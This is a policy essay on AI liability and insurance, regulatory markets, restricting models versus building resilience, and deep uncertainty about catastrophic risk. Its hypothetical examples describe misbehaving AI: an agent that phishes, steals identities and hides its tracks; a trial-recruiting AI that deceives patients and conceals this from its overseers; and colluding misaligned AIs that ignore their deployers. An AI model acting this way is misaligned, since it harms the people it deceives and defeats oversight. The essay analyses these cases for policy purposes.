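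Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would apply a narrow form of strict liability. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims might have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable. Some civil wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the court would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a person who acted the same way, though the developer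 could try to rebut this.

### A developer acts on its own estimate

Liability prevents harm only if a developer expects to pay, which depends on its own view of the risk. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance, saving an average of $50 million a year (0.5% × $10 billion). A developer that accepts these figures and would have to pay for the accident will buy the safeguard.

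A second developer thinks the risk is a tenth of what others estimate. It puts the chance at 0.1% without the safeguard and 0.05% with it, so it expects the safeguard to save only $5 million a year and declines to spend $30 million on it. Strict liability has made the developer take the whole loss into account, and it has done so honestly. But if the higher estimate is right, its decision leaves the public bearing an extra $50 million of expected harm each year.

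Compulsory insurance can give the second developer a reason to adopt the safeguard even if it still believes the lower estimate. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer believes the higher estimate. Leaving out overheads and profit, the premium is $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the developer can save $50 million by spending $30 million on the safeguard. The law has to compel the developer to insure because, by its own estimate, the cover is worth only $10 million.

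Filan raised this problem in the interview, and Weil accepted it. People who took existential risk seriously, at Anthropic for example, would have a reason to be careful, but "Yann LeCun doesn't believe in x-risk really". Weil granted that LeCun, then at Meta, would be less worried. He proposed compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious party a say in the decision. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that the required cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model.

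The details of the insurance matter a great deal, as a few variations on the example show.

| The developer's situation | Yearly saving it expects from the safeguard | Does it spend the $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the higher estimate and can pay $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Thinks the chances are ten times lower | $5 million | No |
| Accepts the higher estimate but has only $2 billion to lose | $10 million | No |
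| Is fully insured, and the safeguard halves its $100 million premium | $50 million | Yes |
| Is fully insured, and pays the same premium either way | Nothing | No |
| Insures itself, using its own low estimate | $5 million | No |

The fifth developer has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance, which insurers call moral hazard. The sixth shows a problem with Weil's exception for companies that can insure themselves, since the largest developers are the most able to use it.

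Compulsory insurance also isn't neutral between the sceptic and the pessimist. If the sceptical developer is right, it spends $30 million on a safeguard worth $5 million, and its premium is still ten times its expected losses. Unlike a payment to victims, the premium is due every year whether or not any harm occurs. The insurer at least has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, since it loses money if the premium is too low and loses customers to any competitors if it is too high. Weil suggested to Filan that a regulator could set the required cover according to the worst harm it thought a system could do. The regulator would still have to judge how bad an accident could be, while the insurer judged how likely it was.

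Another reason not to rely on developers' own estimates is that the company most willing to race ahead with powerful AI agents is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has overvalued the prize. If this is right, liability alone has the least influence on the company that most needs deterring. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in insurance as the remedy, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

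### Disasters too large to pay for

The developer with only $2 billion to lose is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because a court can't collect more money than the developer has. Trout finds that this isn't much of a problem for the richest companies, at least for losses of up to about $20 billion, which he takes to be the limit of commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Being judgment-proof is a problem for smaller developers, and for all developers if the disaster is large enough. Weil told Filan that policies usually stop at around $10 billion, which Filan calculated would cover about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use.

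Weil would deal with larger disasters by making companies pay for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was:

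0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The court therefore adds $20 million per patient in punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm the victim suffered. The developer pays this extra amount for the catastrophe it risked, because no court could have made it pay if the catastrophe had happened.

This sum matches the risk only if a near miss was certain to occur. If a near miss had a one in ten chance of occurring, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which is already at Trout's limit for insurance. Rarer near misses would require even larger awards, and the scheme does nothing to prevent a catastrophe that comes without a warning incident.

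Weil (2024) acknowledges this in *The limits of liability*. Filan had raised a sharper version of the worry with him, that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would probably reveal their danger first, because their goals were narrow or because they tried to seize control and failed. He didn't think many such cases were necessary, since merely expecting them would make companies more careful. But he worried that companies might fix the faults that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe, and he accepted that other policies would be needed if warnings were unlikely.

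### Can a jury put a number on it?

The award in Weil's example depends almost entirely on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that believed the company's experts might put the probability at 0.02% and award $200 million, while one that believed the patients' experts might put it at 2% and award $20 billion. Liability for ordinary injuries can work without an agreed probability, as it was supposed to, but punitive damages for near misses require one.

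Weil has a good reply, which is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, and must also know which precautions would help. A jury can at least study how a particular system failed. He also told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. (Some people doubt that such probabilities mean anything at all, which is a different objection.)

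The errors might not cancel out, since jurors in a frightening case might all lean the same way. But punitive damages have the advantage of giving even sceptical developers a reason to be careful. An executive who thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe may still believe that it will cause an embarrassing accident and that a jury will be alarmed, and he will want to avoid paying the damages.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion by using a set formula for damages. Damages would rise with the number of items that applied to a case from a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objected that many of the items are matters of degree and that the formula was fairly arbitrary. A legislature could write a better formula into law, but its members would have to agree in advance on how seriously to take each sign of danger.

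The legal obstacles are also large. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In the drug-trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil told Filan not to expect courts to change the doctrine for him, since they hadn't done so for the better-known scholars Polinsky and Shavell. A legislature could remove the requirement for recklessness, though constitutional limits might remain.

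### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual example of insurers pricing the risk of a disaster when there have been hardly any past accidents. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made clear who was liable, required operators to carry insurance and committed the government to covering larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in a body now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect each plant, and a poor result raises the premium.

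Trout cites a 1981 study that used insurers' premiums to estimate the risk of a serious accident involving damage to the reactor core. The premiums implied about one such accident per 400 years of reactor operation, fifty times the rate of one per 20,000 years in the latest government-commissioned report at the time. A premium also includes profit and an allowance for uncertainty, so it isn't a pure forecast. But a 1992 study compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers, who had money at stake, were closer to the truth than the official experts.

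However, the insurers bore only part of the risk, because policy limits protected them from the worst losses. The pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. The industry created its own safety body, through which operators inspect one another, only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Supporters of AI liability disagree about whether to copy the liability rules for nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends strict liability for the developer alone, with compulsory insurance and a cap. He argues that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so a cap set well above them gives up very little and keeps premiums affordable. He doubts that liability beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful. Weil rejects the cap. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear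 plant safe and regulators can require them to do it, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the very worst outcomes, which a cap would pass to the public.

### Insurers without loss data

Insurers would again have to price AI risk without a record of large accidents. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could compare one developer's risk with another's, because they have struggled to do this for cybersecurity. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the premium would depend on crude facts such as a company's size and the industries it serves, and the safeguard in the earlier example would not affect it.

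Trout accepts the difficulty but thinks insurers have other ways to influence a developer. They can refuse cover unless the company adopts certain protections, as cyber insurers have done with two-step logins. Even a crude premium makes risky business more expensive, so companies would do less of it. His review of past disasters gives more mixed evidence. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Before September 2001, commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers seem able to price a danger they have thought of, even with little data, but they might not think of a sufficiently strange AI accident.

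Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve almost nothing. If it covered many companies and many minor harms, required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would mostly collect premiums and wait to see what happened. He would instead apply a mandate to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. These developers would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not buy it from their own insurance subsidiaries.

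Nobody sells such a policy now. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of that amount per year, compared with at most 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. He would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that they own together, and would otherwise have the state make insurers form a pool. Without a mutual or a pool, a duty to insure could amount to a ban on frontier AI, and a sceptic would be right to treat it as one. A single pool would also have no competitors to undercut an excessive premium, although a mutual would return any surplus to its members.

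### Private regulators and beliefs about risk

Another proposal, a regulatory market, would have private regulators check AI developers directly. The government would set safety targets and license the regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market with evolutionary game theory, in which developers and regulators gradually copy their most successful peers.

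Researchers found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Companies behave well when a competent regulator is watching, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties. It then stops paying for good tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Paying every regulator and taking the money back from those that miss something works better, but the government must be able to discover what they missed.

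Whether the market is worth having depends on what one believes about the risk. In the model, a company that skips safety work finishes s times as fast, but with probability d a disaster wipes out its gains. Ignoring the small cost of the safety work, companies as a group do better by being careful when:

(1 − d) × s < 1

If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, companies do better overall when they all take care once the chance of disaster passes 33%. But each company still gains by overtaking a careful rival, so without regulation they keep racing until the chance reaches about 78%. Regulation can help between those two figures, and below 33% it mainly slows companies down. If skipping safety makes development four times as fast, the lower figure rises to 75%. Bova and colleagues consider an example in which language models carry a 50% chance of disaster and a fourfold speed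 advantage, and conclude that the market would mostly regulate too much.

This result seems strange for a technology with an even chance of disaster, but the basic model counts only the companies' own losses. When the researchers added harm to outsiders, set in their example at 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner, the market improved welfare in many more cases. People who disagree about the risk will therefore also disagree about the need for private regulators. The model suggests that a mistake about the risk does less damage under the market than under direct government regulation with equally good tests. A government regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also keeps slowing companies down when the danger is low, whereas private regulators tend to stop checking when it is no longer profitable.

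### The case against liability

The economic case against strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their systems cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose an AI tool for hospitals would bring society $100 million in benefits, including $20 million for its developer, and cause $30 million in expected harm. Society would gain a net $70 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $10 million and wouldn't release the tool. Weil replies that the government should subsidise the benefits directly, as it already does for some research, rather than excuse the harm. That would solve the problem if officials could tell which tools deserved a subsidy, but they would again have to judge an uncertain technology in advance.

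Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, argues more broadly in Hyperdimensional that software has driven American growth for at least two decades while largely free of liability, because developers disclaim it in their contracts and lawyers have struggled to define careful programming. He fears that lawsuits could end this. He also thinks liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, since managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. If he is right on both counts, liability would burden useful everyday products more than the rare dangerous ones.

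For ordinary risks, Ball would let developers and their customers divide responsibility by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. One of his readers objected that a bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer injures her and doesn't pay, she bears the loss, even though the developer could have done much more to prevent it. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but he says they wouldn't suit catastrophes. For those, he suggests that pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution, which is close to Trout's view.

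Some harms would escape liability whatever the rule. Weil's example is election misinformation, which rarely gives any one person a claim. If a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading developer then rushes out an unsafe model, no court will hold the company that published the details responsible. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and a foreign developer may have no assets within the court's reach. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harms are a normal result of how companies build and sell AI. Even a simple case raises hard questions of jurisdiction, as when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

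### Bills and exclusions

American legislators became more interested in liability in the autumn of 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, supporters argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The bill covers criminal as well as civil liability. Companies generally can't insure against criminal punishment, so the criminal part would influence executives only to the extent that they believed in the risk themselves.

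Senators were also negotiating a "duty of care". In negligence law, a court applies such a duty after an injury. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a version that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This is closer to an approval system, because an official would have to judge the risk before any injury. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Weil had told Filan that new regulation should expressly preserve people's right to sue.

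A House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After Democrats won both chambers in November, they were preparing bills on subjects that included company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). These were all still proposals. The European Union had revised its Product Liability Directive but, as Tran notes, never adopted its separate proposed directive on AI liability.

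Insurers had begun to limit what they would cover. In December 2025 Trout found that few policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements. But more insurers were writing exclusions for AI, and some had started to sell separate cover for it. As for large accidents, Trout considered it almost certain that existing policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A law that required developers to carry insurance but let insurers keep those exclusions could leave an AI-caused blackout uninsured.

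## Should policy restrict powerful AI or strengthen defences against its misuse?

Liability and insurance let developers release a model as long as somebody can pay for the damage. A government that fears damage nobody can pay for has to consider other strategies, such as nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands by restricting models, chips or knowledge. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks, on the assumption that the capability will spread anyway.

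### Slow adoption and fast attackers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson considered Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the car. He found that the economic evidence mostly supported them. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he then asked what would follow if they were wrong. He pointed out that cars had never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses, whereas Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given a 60% chance that AI would begin to improve itself by 2028.

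Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal after all, because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers don't foresee. He wrote that treating it as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. He didn't specify the regulations.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that their views on jobs and on misuse rest on different arguments. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies must first build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, none of which an attacker has to do. Their optimism about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability) and on how well society prepares. Thompson can therefore accept the argument about the economy and reject the one about misuse. Someone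 else might expect mass unemployment within five years and still think that defenders will stay ahead of hackers.

The arguments are not completely independent, though, because organisations that adopt AI slowly will also be slow to use it for their own protection. A hospital that needs three years to bring AI into its billing department may need as long to bring it into computer security, and criminals won't wait that long to use it. So if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the economy will adopt AI slowly, their plan for defending against misuse will be harder to carry out. They acknowledge part of this problem when they list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk.

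### What counts as extraordinary

Thompson had left the term vague, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It may be precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It may limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it may bypass the normal process of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification they would require.

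SB 1047 had two of these three features, because it was precautionary and applied to developers, but a legislature passed it in the ordinary way. The Trump administration's actions in June 2026 had all three. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how officials banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. Less than two weeks earlier, the White House had announced a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of the month.

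Kapoor and Narayanan consider a restriction more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the risk. Thompson worries that no such alternative would be good enough, so whether his regulations are extraordinary depends partly on the question they disagree about.

### Why restriction may not last

Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan think it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and a rival state can match the best models within months. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who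 favours restriction to say in advance where it would stop.

They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears at once, leaving a country that relied on it with few other defences. Their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that a market with only a few permitted models would spread each model's flaws to everything built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the few companies allowed to build them would have the deep access that safety work requires.

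Advanced chips are a partial exception to the claim that AI has no equivalent of uranium, a material whose supply governments can restrict. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, but doubt that such controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Leicht and Phillips-Robins put more weight on controlling chips, because a government can't get them back once it has let them leave the country.

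Kapoor and Narayanan find some support in history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, though the law that passed was much narrower. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software but later had to relax the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. But in both cases society could survive the misuse it feared, so the examples are weaker evidence about a capability whose first serious misuse might kill millions of people.

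### Defences for computers and against disease

For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which can't afford to do it themselves. They would also extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that for years have found flaws far faster than any human. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and had money to fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet worms were painful, and that teenagers brought down large websites.

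For biology, they focus on the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker still needs after getting advice from a model. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking dangerous materials, using AI to judge how risky a new compound is, and running exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. Several of these measures are restrictions too, but they apply to materials instead of models, so they would also stop an attacker who had never used AI.

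These measures need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a ban on a model needs only the president. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at all three, and they think the solution is to repair the ordinary policymaking process. That may be right in the long run, but a legislator choosing this year has to compare the ban with the defences that government will actually build. Taxpayers, hospitals and software makers who did nothing to create the new danger also have to pay for resilience, while AI companies do not.

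### The case for restriction

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already answered the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that ordinary controls are useful while AI is close to human level, mainly because they give people time to find something better. It doesn't think the offence-defence balance applies to AI systems that pursue their own goals. If the attacker's and defender's systems are both misaligned in this way, they might make a deal with each other and ignore the people who deployed them.

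They also doubt that spreading a technology widely helps a government respond to surprises. After a large attack, for example, a government could cut off money to foreign terrorist groups more easily if there were a few large banks than if there were thousands of cryptocurrencies. They deny wanting to ban open-weight models while leaving big companies alone. They would rather regulate the companies, whose models they expected to become dangerous "long before" the open ones did.

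Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment, make a narrower case for restriction that doesn't depend on superintelligence. They argue that a restricted release gives defenders a head start. In software, a few weeks may be enough, because the company that owns the code can fix it. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer to put in place. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible, so some harm would occur even if the government prepared well.

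They don't want AI to be licensed the way new medicines are, because they fear licensing would be arbitrary and damage the industry. They want officials to start with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main body for testing AI, and to build the capacity to evaluate open-weight models. If the government doesn't prepare in this way, they expect it to resort to crackdowns led by the security services when it becomes frightened. Kapoor and Narayanan make much the same prediction about a government that fails to invest in resilience.

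The usefulness of a delay depends on how soon open-weight models catch up, how quickly defenders can use the time, and whether society could recover from a successful attack. There is now some evidence on each.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software. It judged the model too good at hacking to offer to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access, meaning that defenders get a capability before everyone else.

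Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) describes a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase in fixes to both a better model and improvements in how the company's engineers directed the models and filtered their results.

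Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that by late May many security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. The lack of a disaster proves little, since most attackers didn't have the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a better comparison for sceptics, because it seemed about as capable on several tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

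In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Mythos’ ability to find flaws and its ability to write programs that exploit them.

On exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equal had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

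The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, code that other AI tools had already examined thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

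The restriction probably kept a real advance in exploitation away from attackers for a time. It is less certain that defenders needed this model. A government could have paid for a large search with older models, a resilience policy that would have required no restriction.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting closed models gives defenders time only until open-weight models have the same capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, had similar cyber capabilities to a closed model from February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are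 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Open models are somewhat closer on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

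All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open developers would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If those developers had kept to the old trend, that seven-month jump would have given defenders about seven more months.

Still, nearly every estimate is in months, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan and makes the AI Futures Project's "long before" look optimistic. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the argument about Mythos no longer mattered. That goes too far, because a few months can be very useful to someone who is ready to use them. But a restriction meant to last for years would also have to cover open-weight models. The White House's voluntary reviews don't, according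 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot took a middle course between open release and restriction. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cybersecurity from the training data and from the exercises used in later training. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), it wanted to keep the model's general programming skill without releasing weights that would enable cyberattacks beyond what anyone could already carry out.

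On Moonshot's own hacking test, filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the hacking skill seems to come with being good at programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

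Kapoor and Narayanan count removing dual-use capabilities as a form of nonproliferation, and object that defenders lose a tool that determined attackers can rebuild. Somebody with the weights could train Kimi on the missing material, though this would take more work than removing a refusal. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software. Filtering therefore makes the model slightly less useful to both defenders and attackers, and the score alone can't show which of them loses more.

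### How fast do defenders patch?

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. It also describes an attacker who turned a newly announced flaw into a working attack in nine hours.

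A simple model shows how delay and faster patching work together. Suppose half of all organisations install a fix within m days, half of the rest within the next m days, and so on. If attackers can first use the flaw t days after the fix is available, the share of organisations still exposed is:

exposed share = 2^(−t/m)

| Defenders' head start (t) | Still exposed if the median is 43 days | Still exposed if the median is 21.5 days |
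|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 99% | 99% |
| 93 days | 22% | 5% |
| 4 months | 14% | 2% |
| 7 months | 3% | 0.1% |

In this model, halving the patching time has the same effect as doubling the head start. A government that can't extend the head start could get the same benefit by helping hospitals update their computers faster. The real figures would be worse, since some organisations never install the fix and defenders spend part of the head start finding the flaw.

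Restricting closed models helps much less once a software fix is public, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. An Anthropic study found that AI needs hours to exploit such a flaw, where human specialists used to need weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had used the fixes for six Firefox releases to exploit the flaws before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. By then, withholding the best closed models could no longer prevent this kind of attack. The remaining defence is to deliver updates faster and limit the damage when they arrive late.

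Ruth and Daniel, the two officials with opposite views of a flaw-finding model, would both find support here. Daniel's software company fixed its code remarkably quickly, but Ruth's hospital is still waiting to install the update.

### Can society recover?

Society can learn from early cyberattacks, as it did from internet worms, because companies can usually restore their data and rebuild their networks. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can still kill people before systems are restored. A pandemic can't be undone in the same way, and the first one might be the worst.

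The time available is also much shorter than the time needed. Suppose a country needs two years to set up pathogen surveillance, and open models trail closed ones by six months. If work starts only when a closed model shows a dangerous biological capability, restricting that model protects the country for only six months of those two years. AISI cautions that its measurements of hacking don't carry over to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But for any lag of a few months, the work has to start before the capability appears.

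Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible too. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor its use, ban customers or withdraw it. This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to encourage open releases, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend encouraging releases cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can change course on funding or future releases, but it can't recall models people have already downloaded. Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's other resilience measures, such as early warning systems, would help however AI develops, and their opponents accept many of them.

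### Which beliefs favour which strategy

Doubt about AI capabilities favours resilience, because people commit cyberattacks without AI and epidemics can start naturally. Updating hospital computers, for example, prevents harm even if AI never develops the feared capabilities. Doubt about risk is a weaker argument for resilience, because someone who thinks existing defences are adequate, or that hardly anyone will attack, has little reason to support either strategy.

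| Belief | What it favours |
|---|---|
| AI will never help attackers much | Resilience against the attackers who already exist |
| AI will help attackers, but defenders can fix things quickly and recover from what they miss | Resilience, with a short delay before public release |
| AI will help attackers cause irrecoverable harm, and defences take years to build | Restriction for as long as it works, and defences begun now |
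| A very capable AI may itself turn against people | Restriction and alignment research, since ordinary defences may fail |
| AI will be very capable, but few people will misuse it and existing defences are good | Little of either |

Policy needs to both restrict powerful AI and strengthen defences when the harm would be too great to absorb and open models would catch up before the defences were ready. The restriction then gives defenders more time, but this helps only if somebody pays for their work. Project Glasswing's strength was that it gave software makers the model and the credits to run it during the delay. A restriction on a model that could help design a pathogen would need a similar budget for surveillance and vaccines, most of which would have to be spent before anyone knew whether such a model was coming.

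## Can a government justify acting without an agreed probability of catastrophe?

If a government pays for defences against an AI-designed pathogen before any model can design one, taxpayers will want to know how likely such a pathogen is. So will a company that has to hold back a product because of the same risk. Nobody can give them an agreed figure. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision can't agree on the probabilities of its outcomes.

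### Can anyone estimate the risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They suspect the estimates are too high, but their main complaint is that nobody can justify them to a doubter. They think forecasters cannot do so by pointing to similar past events, reasoning from a reliable theory or showing a good record of earlier forecasts.

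An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no precedent. People have compared it to animal extinctions and to the Industrial Revolution, though neither helps us much in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

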